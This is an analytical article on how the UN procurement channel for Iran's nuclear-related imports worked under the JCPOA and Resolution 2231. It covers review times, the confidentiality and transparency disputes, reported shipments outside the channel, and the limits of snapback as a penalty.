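Britain seems to have objected while the parties were still consulting each other, before the formal procedure began, so the "negative vote" was probably not a vote on a proposal. Only an exporting government could submit a proposal, and by Salehi's account Iran had sent this request to the Joint Commission. The official count also shows no refusals by June 2017.

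The accounts of Britain's change of mind all come from Iranian officials, who had an interest in presenting it as a broken promise. Their legal argument was reasonable, since the deal set no limit on Iran's supplies of uranium ore. But the deal limited Iran's stock of enriched uranium, and several hundred tonnes of natural uranium would have been useful to a government that planned to expand enrichment quickly if the deal collapsed.

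Kazakhstan still wanted to make the sale, and its representative told the UN Security Council in June 2017 that the country was ready to supply more uranium, as it had in 2015 when Iran gave up enriched uranium under the deal. That December, Kazatomprom's chairman said that the company was still waiting for the six powers' permission and had extended the contract to 2020, according to Tasnim's *Kazakhstan Says Ready to Provide Iran with Concentrated Uranium*. The sale of 950 tonnes had thus stalled for well over a year, but the statistics included no proposal, refusal or withdrawal for it.

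### What a withdrawal can mean

Of the 37 proposals, the Council refused four and governments withdrew nine. The published figures do not show in how many of those nine cases reviewers had privately warned the government off. Objections may therefore have stopped as few as four sales or as many as 13, about a third of the total.

A government might also withdraw a proposal because the buyer cancelled the order, the application contained a mistake, or an engineer found that the machine fell below the control threshold. None of these reasons would suggest that the Iranian buyer was dishonest. A withdrawal after a private warning would not prove dishonesty either, since the warning might concern missing paperwork.

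Albright and Stricker reported that a proposal for display goods was withdrawn in 2016. This must have been the first withdrawal, on 1 June, because there were no others that year. The Joint Commission did not clarify the rules for temporary exports until 19 September, so confusion about the procedure is a likelier explanation than suspicion of the buyer, though the exhibition may simply have ended.

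Some governments may have preferred to withdraw a proposal rather than have it formally refused. A participant at the Vienna panel stressed that no state would be "black listed" if the Council turned down its proposal, which suggests that exporting states were worried about this.

The last refusal in the table shows that at least one member besides the United States was willing to block a sale. President Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States was leaving the nuclear deal, and it left the Working Group the next day (van Oosterom 2018, *Letter dated 12 June 2018 from the Security Council Facilitator*). The refused proposal was still under review five weeks later, so the objection must have come from one of the six remaining members.

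### Disputes over time, forms and military buyers

Most of what is known about the early disputes comes from Albright and Stricker, who interviewed unnamed officials from several organisations and governments in the deal. The officials complained chiefly about Russia, and one accused it of trying to manipulate the whole process, so they were probably Western. Russia's side is harder to find, and its representative did not mention the channel in the Council's June 2017 debate.

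The officials thought the review period was too short because it left each agency only a few days for a proposal. This was especially difficult if the buyer had once been under sanctions or might have links to the military. But they had few proposals to review. *Letter dated 13 June 2017 from the Security Council Facilitator* (Cardi, 2017) forwarded a Joint Commission report that recorded seven meetings and ten proposals in about six months. Time was probably short because several agencies in each capital had to share the same few weeks, and governments could have eased that themselves by giving the work to fewer people.

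At the Vienna panel, Erik Marzolf, a UN official, said that reviews had taken between 42 and 58 calendar days. Even the fastest took longer than the roughly 38 days needed for an undisputed sale without an extension.

Reviews also became slower. The Facilitators put the average at under 46 days in June 2017, under 49 that December and under 51 in June 2018. These averages cover every proposal since 2016, so the newer reviews must have taken longer, roughly 52 days for those completed in the second half of 2017 and 56 for those completed in the first half of 2018. A sale with a full extension takes about 52 days. Reviewers were therefore probably using the extension routinely by 2018, and referrals to the Joint Commission or public holidays may explain the additional days. This supports the officials' view that 20 days was too few. It is weaker evidence that they needed several more weeks,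 because officials with a later deadline may start later.

Iran and some others saw less reason for long investigations. The VCDNP account cites an unnamed participant in Vienna who described the review as a technical exercise and saw no reason to refuse a proposal that was consistent with the deal and the resolution. Albright and Stricker would have refused any sale to an Iranian trading company or to a buyer with a link to the Revolutionary Guards, regardless of the paperwork.

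In a smaller dispute, Western governments wanted applicants to fill in a compulsory online form. Russia objected, so the UN offered an optional form that governments could scan and email. Albright and Stricker compared this to ordering from Amazon by scanning a handwritten list that a clerk then has to retype. They worried about typing errors and delays but conceded that the method was manageable while there were few proposals. There were 37 in two and a half years.

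The officials did not report Russia's reasons, but Russia may have objected only to making a form compulsory. Neither the deal nor the resolution obliged governments to use one, and in June 2016 Russia itself proposed a form, also optional, for governments that wanted to sell conventional weapons to Iran. Those sales needed the Council's approval under a separate rule. The Council's members could not agree to adopt Russia's form.

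The argument about military buyers was more serious. Albright and Stricker suspected that Iran treated military uses as outside the Working Group's remit so that it could order goods under a civilian cover and the group could not block the sale if it found out. But the wording of Annex IV gave Iran's reading some support. Saberi said in Vienna that the channel had been among the last things the negotiators settled, because the parties had held "mutually exclusive principled positions". A text written that way was likely to leave room for both readings. China came closest to supporting Iran's view in public when its representative told the Council in June 2017 that he hoped the deal's bodies would "work within their mandates", though he did not mention military sales.

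No known proposal tested the question. None of the first 16 named a military user, and by June 2018 no government had asked the Council to approve a missile-related sale. In November 2016, one government did ask for approval under the separate rule on heavy weapons. The Council's members could not agree, and Cardi returned the request on 28 February 2017. Disagreement in the Council was enough to stop a sale under that rule but not in the procurement channel, so in the channel it mattered much more whether the Working Group had looked into the buyer's military links.

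### Telling exporters about the channel

For the channel to work, exporting governments had to know it existed. Oyarzun Marchesi held an open briefing for UN members in March 2016, and Cardi held another in July 2017. The UN put the guide and the forms online in its six official languages, and the Working Group issued updated versions in September 2017. Members of the group also approached other governments directly.

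It is hard to tell whether any of this worked. By December 2017 the UN's pages on the resolution had received more than 250,000 views, and four governments had submitted a total of 24 proposals. Researchers and journalists read such pages too, so the views are a poor measure of exporters' interest. Albright and Stricker thought that many governments were slow to change their procedures even after the UN had told them what to do. In the second half of 2016, one government reported to the Facilitator on how it had brought its laws into line with the resolution.

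Outreach became more urgent in the spring of 2018, when two governments told the UN about listed goods that had been sent to Iran without approval. Iran replied in a 1 June letter that the exporting state was responsible for seeking approval, and encouraged the UN to do more outreach because some governments did not know the rules. This explanation suited Iran because it put the fault with the sellers, but the Secretary-General also called for more work to explain the channel, based on what governments had told his staff. The EU asked national export-control agencies to contact companies directly, and by the end of the year the Working Group had a set of standard messages for governments to use.

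## What reviewers and the public could see

Reviewers in the Procurement Working Group first learned about a buyer from the application and the end-use certificate. Applicants could leave some useful details out of the application, including the price and the technical data sheet. The JCPOA Joint Commission's notes for applicants set stricter rules for the certificate. The end user had to choose one of four options: use the goods as received, build them into a named product, resell them to named customers, or send them home after a trade fair. The end user also promised not to use the goods "and any replica thereof" for weapons, which mattered if engineers could take a machine apart and copy it. Applicants had to print the certificate on official Iranian letterhead, spell out unfamiliar abbreviations in company names and avoid digital signatures.

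These rules could expose a careless fraud, but a well-prepared front company could have met all of them with a real address and a plausible product. To catch such a company, reviewers needed information that the buyer had not given them.

### Intelligence and earlier refusals

Some of that knowledge came from intelligence agencies. For example, the agency for the German state of Baden-Württemberg reported that Iran had kept trying throughout 2016 to buy goods for its long-range missile programme, which needed precise manufacturing equipment. But a government with information about a buyer did not have to share it. A member that refused a sale could choose whether to give its reasons to the Coordinator, who passed on whatever members supplied to the exporting state. If the dispute went to the Joint Commission, the refusing member was expected to explain its decision as far as it could without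 revealing confidential information.

An exporting state could therefore receive a refusal without explanation. Two reviewers could also each have held half the evidence against a buyer and approved the sale because that half looked weak on its own. The six powers could reduce this risk by conferring without Iran, as they reportedly did over the Kazakh uranium.

The six reviewing governments also shared a record of earlier refusals as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to which Iran did not belong. Before a member approves a dual-use sale that another has refused, it consults the government that refused, according to the group's *How do NSG participants exchange information?* Albright and Stricker describe a parallel record for unlisted goods that governments have stopped under catch-all rules. For example, if Sweden refused a sale of capacitors to an Iranian company and the company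 then tried France, the French licensing officer could find the refusal and ask the Swedish government why.

Albright and Stricker, who relied largely on unnamed officials from the six powers, do not report what happened to Russia's proposal to delete the refusals concerning Iran. In 2017 they still described the refusals as an extensive body of information that suppliers needed, so the proposal probably failed.

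With a record of past refusals, an agency that had only a few days to review a proposal could quickly find and call a government that had already investigated the buyer. If the record had been deleted, the agency would have had to investigate the buyer from scratch, and a buyer that one country had turned down could have approached another that did not know about the refusal.

Still, many refusals dated from the general ban, and a reviewer who counted every one against the buyer would have blocked trade that the deal was meant to allow. Governments could have kept the record of refusals useful by noting which sales they had refused because the buyer had lied.

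### Checks after delivery

The exporting state had the right to visit the buyer and check the goods, but Albright and Stricker knew of no reported visits by mid-2017. They doubted that many countries would send teams to Iran, and thought China in particular might not be diligent. In autumn 2018 the Washington Institute was still urging the United States to press Russia and China to verify the end use of what they supplied to the exempt nuclear projects.

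Later official reports do not show whether anyone carried out a check. The Council had approved 37 sales by June 2024, according to the UN Security Council's *Seventeenth six-month report of the Facilitator* (2024), which does not mention checks. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2025), from the channel's last year, does not mention them either.

The lack of reported checks is weak evidence that none took place. The Joint Commission's procedures did not require an exporting state to report what it found. Extra subjects could be added to the Commission's half-yearly reports only if every member of the Working Group agreed, so Iran or any other member could have kept checks out of them. German officials, for example, could have visited an Iranian car factory every year without the UN's public documents mentioning it.

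The gap affected reviewers as well as the public: unless the exporting government volunteered its findings, reviewers had to judge a buyer's second order without knowing what had happened to the first. Albright and Stricker proposed requiring any state that checked dual-use goods to report the outcome to the Security Council and the IAEA. Such reports would have taken little effort and would also have shown which exporters never checked.

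### The confidentiality rules

In January 2016, the Joint Commission adopted a one-page *Statement on Confidentiality in the Procurement Working Group* along with its other procedures. The statement required each party to the deal to prevent unauthorised disclosure of the information in a proposal or its supporting documents. The parties also promised not to take commercial advantage of that information and to respect the owners' proprietary rights. The Coordinator marked the papers "PWG in Confidence" before passing them on. The statement set no date after which the parties could release anything, and no penalty for a leak.

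The UN Security Council went further in its own note, under which members had to treat as confidential all documents that the Council created, sent or received under the arrangements for Resolution 2231, not just the proposals. If a Council member asked for a vote against a recommendation, its written explanation would not become an official document.

Officials nevertheless described the channel as transparent. In the UN Security Council's *Six-month report of the Facilitator* (2016), Oyarzun Marchesi called confidentiality "one of my priorities" but also gave "high priority to transparency", by which he meant explaining the rules to governments. The Secretary-General later called the channel a "transparency and confidence-building mechanism" (United Nations (2022)), meaning that it gave assurance about what Iran was buying, based on information that only governments could see.

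### Two reports on the same five proposals

The Joint Commission's procedures called for more detail than the public received. Every six months, the Coordinator was to send the Security Council a list of all proposals from that period and any still pending from earlier ones. The list was to show whether the Commission had recommended approval or refusal, whether the Commission itself had reviewed the proposal after a dispute, and how far any pending review had got. The list did not have to name the goods or the buyer. The procedures themselves were missing from the papers the Commission ordered published in January 2016, although the EU later put the full decision online.

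Two UN Security Council reports from the winter of 2016–17 cover the same five proposals: the *Report of the Joint Commission to the United Nations Security Council* (2016) and the *Second six-month report of the Facilitator* (2017).

| Information on the five proposals | Joint Commission, December 2016 | Facilitator, January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of exporting countries | Two | Two |
| Outcome | Three recommended for approval, two under review | Three approved, two under review |
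| Date of each proposal | Not given | Given |
| Date of each approval | Not given | Given |
| Trigger list or dual-use list | Not given | Given |
| Whether the Commission reviewed a dispute | Not given | Not given |
| Goods, exporting country, buyer and use | Not given | Not given |

The Joint Commission's report gives only totals, in three sentences. It contains no list, and the cover letter doesn't mention a separate one. The Commission may have given the Council a fuller version privately. The Commission's next published report, the UN Security Council's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2017), covered ten proposals in one sentence.

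The Facilitator's report came closer to what was promised in the procedures. Outsiders could use its dates and list categories to work out how long each review had taken and to match the one trigger-list proposal with Russia's yellowcake trade. But the report gave more detail about exempt transfers than about reviewed proposals. For example, it described one exempt transfer as reactor fuel in finished assemblies, but identified four of the five reviewed proposals only as involving items on the dual-use list, which runs from machine tools to capacitors.

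The reports gave even less detail by December 2017. The UN Security Council's *Fourth six-month report of the Facilitator* (2017) gave totals and an average review time, but no dates for individual proposals and no reasons for the refusals it recorded. An outsider reading seven years of further reports would have learned roughly how busy the channel was, but very little about how well the reviewers judged buyers.

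### Arguments for secrecy

The strongest reason for secrecy was commercial. The Chinese government learned from a German application for a machine tool who the customer was, and China has its own machine-tool makers. The promise not to exploit such information dealt with that risk inside the group, but if the UN had published the application, every competitor could have read it.

Secrecy probably also made companies more willing to apply, although this argument does not appear in the official documents. A legal sale to Iran could still embarrass a company with American customers. One that expected publicity might have declined the order, or avoided the review by offering a machine just below the control threshold.

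Governments also had to protect intelligence sources, but this is a weaker argument for keeping decisions from the public. Iran was the country most likely to misuse an explanation of how a front company had been caught, and it sat in the Working Group. Members therefore had good reason to withhold such explanations from the group, but once they had shared one there, keeping it from the public did little to protect the source from Iran.

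Publishing refusals could also have harmed honest buyers. If a carmaker's proposal was refused because its paperwork was incomplete, for example, a public notice might have led its other suppliers to stop selling to it.

### Arguments for publication

Lincy and Milhollin (2017) objected in *Iran's Nuclear Veil* that the public did not know what the Council had approved or what criteria it had used. Outsiders could not check whether reviewers had been too lenient or too harsh with buyers. Critics of the deal could not show that a dangerous sale had gone through, and when Iran complained that Britain had unfairly blocked its uranium purchase, it had no published reason to point to.

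The secrecy also kept exporters from learning from one another's experience. The Nuclear Suppliers Group warned governments about buyers who had been refused, but a company that received an order from one of them had no public record to check. Other sources were disappearing too. In March 2017 Britain stopped publishing its "Iran List" of organisations it suspected of buying for weapons programmes, according to *Iran's Compliance with UNSCR 2231* by the Wisconsin Project, the American research group behind Iran Watch.

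The deal had already removed the best public source on Iran's smuggling, the UN Panel of Experts. Until it was dissolved in January 2016, the Panel described individual cases, including routes and front companies. The Wisconsin Project's *New Guidance on U.N. Procurement Channel Raises Larger Questions* attributed the Panel's end to demands from Iranian negotiators and predicted that less would be known about procurement afterward. The Panel had reported on illegal purchases rather than approved ones, so even detailed reports from the channel could not have replaced its work.

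The UN could have disclosed some details without giving away trade secrets. Albright and Stricker's account of the first 16 proposals lists the types of goods and the buyers' industries without naming any company. With so few proposals, even general details could sometimes identify a sale, as the yellowcake case shows, but the UN could have reduced that risk by waiting a year before publishing. Outsiders could then have judged the reviewers' work from a list giving the type of goods, the industry, the outcome and a broad reason for any refusal. The delay would have made the list less useful as a warning, since a front company can change its name within a year.

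Warnings could have gone to a smaller audience sooner. Albright and Stricker wanted the Joint Commission to tell banks and financial regulators which proposals had been approved or refused, so they could examine payments for sensitive goods that lacked approval. Banks already handle confidential information about their customers. But a bank sees the invoice, not the goods, and would have struggled to recognise a listed item from a vague description.

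Lincy and Milhollin argued that the parties could relax secrecy without renegotiating the deal, because its text kept the Joint Commission's work confidential "unless the Joint Commission decides otherwise". But the deal placed the Working Group under the UN's confidentiality procedure, so relaxing secrecy about procurement would have had to involve the Security Council, which could have amended its own note. The Wisconsin Project's *Roundtable Findings* (2017), from an expert meeting that September, urged the United States to press both bodies for more openness. This was politically difficult because both usually worked by consensus and Iran had a say in the Joint Commission.

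Lincy and Milhollin also proposed that the US Congress set up an independent commission with access to the US government's information. The commission would not have needed Iran's agreement, but it would have lost much of its information about the channel in May 2018, when the United States left the Working Group and stopped receiving the group's papers.

### Iran Watch's proposals

In July 2018, Lincy and Mostatabi made several proposals on Iran Watch that concerned illegal purchases more than approved ones. The first was for the Facilitator to publish a list of dual-use goods that Iran had sought illegally, including items just below the control thresholds. A machine-tool maker could easily have checked such a list, and it would have been useful because most of the cases in the old Panel's 2014 report involved goods that were not on any control list. Publishing it would also have shown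 Iran which goods exporters were watching, but this drawback seems small because Iran already knew which of its orders had been stopped. The greater danger was that cautious companies would refuse every Iranian order for common goods such as pumps and valves, including legitimate orders.

They also wanted the Facilitator to publish patterns in Iran's buying, such as its favoured routes and methods. Some governments already did this. In June 2018 Baden-Württemberg's intelligence agency reported that Iran was using front companies to send goods through China, Malaysia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. A 2017 report from the state of Hessen described the use of academics and research exchanges to obtain technical knowledge. American court cases and sanctions notices contained more such information. A UN summary would have reached more of the exporters who needed it, since a company in Brazil,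 for example, was unlikely to read the annual reports of German state agencies. But routes change, and the Facilitator would have found it hard to name China as a transit country in a report to the Security Council, where China had a veto.

UN confidentiality seems to have been less of an obstacle to such reporting than Lincy and Mostatabi expected, at least for the list of goods. It protected the contents of proposals, and illegal purchases were made without one. The Council's wider rule covered reports of breaches that governments sent to it, but the Secretary-General still publicly described seized weapons and, in 2018, seized dual-use goods. The old Panel's published reports already contained much of the remaining material.

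Their proposal for UN experts to inspect seized goods would have added the most, because it would have produced new evidence. In 2018, to determine whether goods seized on their way to Iran were on the control lists, the UN relied on answers from the manufacturing countries. DeLozier (2018), in *In the Scramble to Save the Iran Deal, Don’t Forget Procurement*, pointed out that no outside party verified those answers. A manufacturing country had an interest in finding that its goods fell below the threshold, since otherwise it would have to admit that it might have let a controlled item out without approval.

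An independent laboratory could often have settled the question. The threshold for carbon fibre, for instance, depends on stiffness, strength and weight, which a technician can measure. UN staff already did comparable work on weapons. They examined the debris of nine ballistic missiles and six cruise missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates from early 2020, and later missile parts that Britain seized at sea in February 2023 (United Nations (2023)).

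Inspection would still have depended on the country holding the goods, and by 2017 some countries had made it difficult for the UN to see items they had seized. DeLozier suspected that governments had never created a proper investigating body because they feared for their sovereignty. Laboratory tests could have shown that a sale needed approval, which was enough to establish a breach, but only for goods stopped in transit. They cannot identify a buyer's intentions.

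## Purchases outside the channel, 2016 to 2026

In April 2018, two governments told the UN about six kinds of goods that suppliers had sent to Iran without the Security Council's approval. The Secretary-General's reports on Resolution 2231 describe no other case involving specific nuclear-related goods between January 2016 and June 2021.

A UN Security Council document of June 2018 made public two reports of shipments to Iran. On 19 April, the United Arab Emirates reported that it had seized four shipments on their way there, containing 40 cylindrical segments of tungsten, 10 capacitors, a titanium rod and a mass spectrometer (a laboratory instrument that sorts atoms by weight). On 27 April, the United States reported that carbon fibre and aluminium alloys had gone to Iran over the past year. Both governments had concluded that the goods met the criteria of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use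 list.

Lincy and Mostatabi explained why such goods attract attention. Tungsten withstands very high temperatures and has uses in nuclear explosives, plutonium processing and missiles. Titanium can be used in reactors and missiles, and both aluminium and carbon fibre can be used in centrifuge rotors.

UN staff asked the countries where the goods were made whether the goods needed approval. The United Nations' *Sixth report of the Secretary-General* (2018) and a UN Security Council report of June 2019 include the answers without naming the countries.

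| Goods | Reported by | Reached Iran, according to that government | Answer to the UN by June 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tungsten segments | Emirates | No | Not on the list, because they were no more than 90% tungsten |
| 10 capacitors | Emirates | No | Not on the list, because they fell short on voltage and stored energy |
| Mass spectrometer | Emirates | No | On the list; investigation continuing |
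| Titanium rod | Emirates | No | Not on the list, according to the exporting company; its government had not examined the rod |
| Carbon fibre | United States | Yes, in 2017 | Not on the list |
| Aluminium alloys, at least 50 tonnes | United States | Yes, in 2016 and 2017 | The manufacturing country's companies had not sent them to Iran; the re-exporting country had no indication that they were on the list |

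The reports mention an intended user only for the titanium rod, and describe that user simply as an Iranian company. The dates are also uncertain. The first report puts the four Emirati seizures in May 2016 and in April, July and December 2017, without specifying which goods were seized when. Later reports mention only May 2016 and April 2017 and do not explain the change. DeLozier wrote that Iran had received the goods the Emirates reported, but Emirati officials had stopped all four shipments.

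### How far each case got

The spectrometer is the strongest case, because the country that seized it and the country that made it both judged that it was on the list. If they were right, someone was moving a controlled instrument to Iran without approval. The manufacturing country was still reviewing the case in December 2018 and investigating it in June 2019. The next four half-yearly reports do not mention the instrument (the United Nations' *Application de la résolution 2231 (2015) du Conseil de sécurité* (2019) and the UN Security Council documents of June 2020, December 2020 and June 2021).

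Such spectrometers can measure the isotopes of uranium, but geologists, hospitals and water companies also use them to measure traces of metals, so the buyer was not necessarily a weapons laboratory. The sale would have been a breach even if a university chemist in Tehran had ordered the instrument through a dealer who had never heard of the channel.

The titanium rod also does not appear in the reports after June 2019. The exporting company's view that the rod was not on the list is the only published judgment to that effect. The manufacturing country had told the UN that it would need to examine the rod to confirm this view. There had been time for an inspection, because the Emirates had seized the rod by the end of 2017.

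In the tungsten and capacitor cases, the manufacturing countries contradicted the Emirates, which had relied on declared specifications or specialised tests. A manufacturer should know what its own alloy contains, but the Emirates had the metal and could test it. The UN reported no further tests. It described the shipments as "re-exports", which suggests that the goods had first gone to a buyer in a third country.

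There was a similar disagreement about the carbon fibre. The United States thought it was on the list, but the country that made it did not. The UN did not publish the fibre's stiffness or strength, so outsiders could not compare it with the list's thresholds.

The answers about the aluminium were less conclusive. The manufacturing country said only that its own companies had not sent the alloys to Iran. The re-exporting country acknowledged that some aluminium exports had gone to Iran before May 2017, but had no indication that they met the criteria. That could mean officials had checked the strength and shape of 50 tonnes of metal, or that they had found nothing suspicious in the invoices.

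The manufacturing countries also said, in answers the UN passed on, that the tungsten, capacitors and carbon fibre needed no approval because they were below the criteria. But the catch-all rule might still have required approval, and the published answers do not show whether anyone considered that rule for the tungsten, for example. A government that did not know the goods were going to Iran could hardly have applied the rule before they left.

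Like the manufacturing countries, the Emirates, a regional rival of Iran, had an interest in the answer. It reported the seizure of May 2016 almost two years later, and both reports arrived in the three weeks before President Trump announced the American withdrawal. These motives do not prove that either side's technical judgment was wrong.

### German intelligence and the missile programme

News stories in 2017 suggested that German intelligence had caught Iran trying to buy nuclear goods outside the channel. UN staff raised the stories with the German government, including at meetings in Berlin that November. According to the United Nations' *Fourth report of the Secretary-General* (2017), German officials pointed to the 2016 report of the domestic intelligence agency, the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution. The agency had found no violation of the nuclear deal, as far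 as it could verify its evidence. On 27 November Germany told the UN that it had no indications of Iranian activity in the country that broke the rules on nuclear purchases.

The state agencies reported a great deal of buying, but mostly for missiles, as in the Baden-Württemberg report for 2016 that Albright and Stricker cited. Baden-Württemberg's report for 2017 listed goods Iran wanted, including German software, vacuum and control technology, measuring devices and electrical equipment with missile uses. Hessen's findings about academics were less specific and could concern nuclear or missile work.

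The federal and state findings are compatible because Resolution 2231 covered missiles and the nuclear deal did not. An illegal purchase for a missile factory could therefore breach the resolution without breaching the deal. Such a purchase evaded the procurement channel only if the channel covered the goods.

Germany also told the UN that it had no evidence of transfers or activities that broke the missile rule, which is harder to reconcile with Baden-Württemberg's account. But the state agency was describing attempts to buy, and an attempt that the authorities stop produces no transfer. The federal government may also have wanted stronger proof before telling the UN of a breach.

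The goods alone rarely settle whether a purchase was nuclear. Missile and centrifuge workshops both need vacuum equipment and precise measuring devices, so an agency that assigns an order to the missile programme must know something about the buyer. If it misjudges the buyer, it will assign the order to the wrong programme. The German reports are still better evidence of missile purchases than of nuclear ones, but the news stories presented them as evidence of nuclear purchases, which the federal government said it had not found.

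Iran said openly that it would keep buying for its missile programme, and argued that the deal did not forbid this. It had little to gain from asking permission. According to the *Letter dated 16 December 2019 from the Security Council Facilitator* (Pecsteen de Buytswerve, 2019), a Council member proposed a sale under the missile rule in August 2019. Three other members asked for a refusal, and the Facilitator, Belgian ambassador Pecsteen de Buytswerve, treated the proposal as rejected. The member that had proposed the sale complained about the outcome.

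Evidence that Iran smuggled missile parts shows that the smuggling networks were still working, and the same dealers could have handled a nuclear order. It does not show that Iran's civilian or nuclear buyers were avoiding the channel, because a missile manufacturer had strong reasons to buy secretly, while a carmaker had a legal route through which most proposals were approved.

### Sanctions, prosecutions and wreckage

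On 17 January 2016, the day after the channel opened, the US Treasury announced sanctions on people and companies involved in buying goods for Iran's ballistic missile programme. American sanctions also named Iranian and North Korean organisations that had worked together on missiles and conventional weapons, including by coordinating shipments. Albright and Stricker mentioned concerns that the two countries were also exchanging nuclear technology, but called these concerns unverified.

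Exporters could learn about Iran's methods from American sanctions and court cases, but these are hard to use as a count of purchases outside the channel. Treasury officials can impose sanctions without a trial, partly on secret evidence. A criminal conviction requires much stronger proof, but prosecutors have to prove a breach of American law, which bans most exports to Iran whether or not the goods are on a nuclear list. An American court could convict someone for sending Iran an ordinary pump that needed no Security Council approval.

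The first report of a seizure can be misleading. In August 2018 the press reported that officials at Heathrow airport had stopped a shipment to Iran with possible missile uses. The British government told the UN that customs officers had seized seal kits, packing rings and O-rings because the exporter had no valid licence. The exporter then applied for a licence and got one, but a count of seizures based on press reports would have recorded the shipment as an attempt to supply Iran's missile programme.

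UN staff also examined the remains of cruise missiles and drones used in the 2019 attacks on Saudi Arabia and judged the weapons to be Iranian. According to the June 2020 UN Security Council report, suppliers had exported one drone's ignition coil to Iran in 2016 and parts of the missiles' fuel system in March 2018. The report does not call these exports illegal, but it shows that foreign parts were reaching Iran's arms makers.

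Nobody could trace nuclear goods in this way, because a centrifuge stays where it is installed. Investigators can read the serial numbers on a missile's parts after it lands in another country. To trace a nuclear import, they would have needed to find the part in Iran or learn of the order from the seller's side.

### Two requests from Iran's atomic energy organisation

The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, the country's nuclear agency, twice tried to buy sensitive materials and facilities from foreign suppliers, according to Albright and Stricker, who thought it did not need or should not have them. A government found out about both requests and made clear that it would refuse the exports. Albright and Stricker did not name the goods, the suppliers or the government.

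They suspected that Iran was testing the system. Iran could ask a supplier for something it had no good reason to buy, see whether the supplier's government noticed, and try another country if the request was caught. After enough attempts, it would know which suppliers and governments were careless. Repeated refusals would do Iran little harm, because it did not have to report its requests.

The requests also have a more innocent explanation. An Iranian buyer could not apply to the channel directly and had to approach a supplier first, so a nuclear agency shopping for equipment it was allowed to have would have done the same. Two requests are too few to distinguish a test of the controls from ambitious shopping, and Albright and Stricker wrote only that the requests "could have been" tests.

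In both cases a government stopped the sale before it reached the channel, so the official statistics include neither a proposal nor a refusal. As with the Kazakh uranium, a count of proposals misses some of the most important decisions.

### Iran's replies

Iran responded to the Emirati and American reports mainly with legal arguments. The Secretary-General's summary of Iran's letter of 1 June 2018 includes no denial that Iranian companies had ordered the goods. In November 2019, Iran's ambassador went further in a reply to Israeli accusations about missiles, writing that the country had done nothing inconsistent with Annex B of the resolution, which also contained the nuclear purchasing rules.

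Iran was largely right that the exporting states had to apply for approval. DeLozier was appalled that a supplier had to explain an illegal sale while the buyer could keep the goods and say nothing. But Iran had itself promised to wait for the Council's approval, so a seller's failure to seek it did not excuse an Iranian buyer who knew it had not been given. To prove a breach by Iran itself, investigators would have had to show that the government knew of the order. Albright and Stricker expected the government to deny involvement in such cases, or to say that the purchase was a mistake or had a civilian purpose.

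Some private buyers and sellers could believably have said they did not know the rules. In December 2017 the Secretary-General reported a general lack of understanding of the resolution, especially among companies. If exporters did not know that a sale needed approval, small Iranian importers may not have known either. The same excuse would have been much less believable from the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, which signed end-use certificates for nuclear purchases.

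### Why seizures cannot give a rate of evasion

The Emirates reported four seizures. If customs officers around the world had caught half of all such shipments, four others would have got through, but if they had caught only one in fifty, the number would have been 196. The UN's reports give no basis for choosing between these figures. At least two of the four seizures involved goods that, according to the countries that made them, were not on the list.

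Comparing the six reported cases with the 37 proposals the channel had received by June 2018 is also uninformative, because the proposals are a nearly complete count of the sales that governments submitted, while the reported cases include only those that two governments detected and chose to disclose.

A lack of reports to the UN did not mean that nothing suspicious had happened. On 8 December 2017 the Secretary-General said his staff had received no reports of nuclear-related transfers that broke the rules since January 2016. The following April, the United Arab Emirates reported seizing four shipments. It had seized at least three of them before the Secretary-General's statement, the earliest by 19 months.

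Governments did not have to report suspected purchases to the Secretary-General. Albright and Stricker wanted to make these reports compulsory and have the UN pass them to the Joint Commission and the IAEA. That would have removed one source of distortion, although a government could still have stayed silent by saying that it was investigating. The UN's published reports list seizures of nuclear-related goods by only one of the four transit countries that Baden-Württemberg's agency had named, the United Arab Emirates.

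Reports of purchases outside the channel stopped after 2018. The Secretary-General had received no new ones by June 2019, and none appeared in a United Nations briefing on the December 2019 report or in the June 2021 report. Iran may have bought less, or bought goods below the thresholds. Detection may also have worsened. DeLozier had warned in 2018 that the American withdrawal would make it harder for the United States and European governments to pool intelligence, which was the best means of finding secret purchases.

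During the same period, Iran openly expanded its enrichment programme. By June 2021 it had installed advanced centrifuges that the deal did not allow. It could have done this without importing materials. Iran had been making centrifuges for years and could have used materials it already had, or it could have reinstalled surplus machines, including some advanced ones, that it had stored under the deal instead of destroying. The expansion is therefore weak evidence of secret imports, though the lack of reports does little to rule them out.

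Despite these problems, the evidence shows that at least one instrument that two governments considered controlled was on its way to Iran without approval. But no published measurement shows that the alloys in the 50 tonnes of aluminium were on the list. No UN report up to June 2021 links any of the six kinds of goods to a secret nuclear plant, and none names a user whose identity would rule out such a link.

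A buyer could also cheat within the channel by giving a false civilian purpose, and if the sale were approved, it would appear in the statistics as an approval. However, Albright and Stricker concluded from the German reports that buying outside the channel was the more common method for missile and military goods.

### Between a complaint and snapback

Even a proven breach would have left the other parties with few useful responses. The deal's dispute procedure began with a complaint to the Joint Commission. A party still dissatisfied at the end of the procedure could notify the Security Council of another party's "significant non-performance" of its commitments. That triggered snapback, which restored the earlier UN sanctions unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote.

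Albright and Stricker called full snapback the only penalty in the deal, but the deal also allowed a dissatisfied party to stop carrying out its own commitments "in whole or in part". A European government could in theory have restored only a few of its sanctions. However, the text also recorded Iran's position that it would treat any renewed sanctions, even partial ones, as grounds to stop carrying out its own commitments. A limited penalty could therefore have led to the same collapse of the deal as full snapback.

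The Council was also unlikely to impose limited penalties. Each one would have required a new resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed. Snapback avoided the veto, but it could only restore the old sanctions as a package. The negotiators had designed it for a major breach by Iran, and it was poorly suited to a customs case in which the exporting state may have been the one at fault.

No government was likely to end the deal over ten capacitors, and this probably weakened the investigations as well as the punishment. A manufacturing country that supported the deal had little reason to look hard for a breach if finding one would help the deal's opponents and lead to no proportionate remedy. There is no direct evidence that any government held back for this reason, but the unfinished inquiries into the spectrometer and the rod are what one would expect if some had.

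Albright and Stricker proposed a series of smaller penalties. The other parties could slow or halt approvals in the channel, reduce civil nuclear cooperation or add sanctions, and restore financial sanctions if breaches continued. Slowing approvals would have been the easiest, since a single member could already block a sale, but it would have penalized legitimate buyers for other people's smuggling. A carmaker waiting for a machine tool, for example, would have had less reason to use the channel next time.

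Governments could punish their own exporters under national law, the most practical sanction available. This worked best against a company that had knowingly broken the rules at home, and much less well if the dealer was abroad, the front company had closed or the local authorities were not interested.
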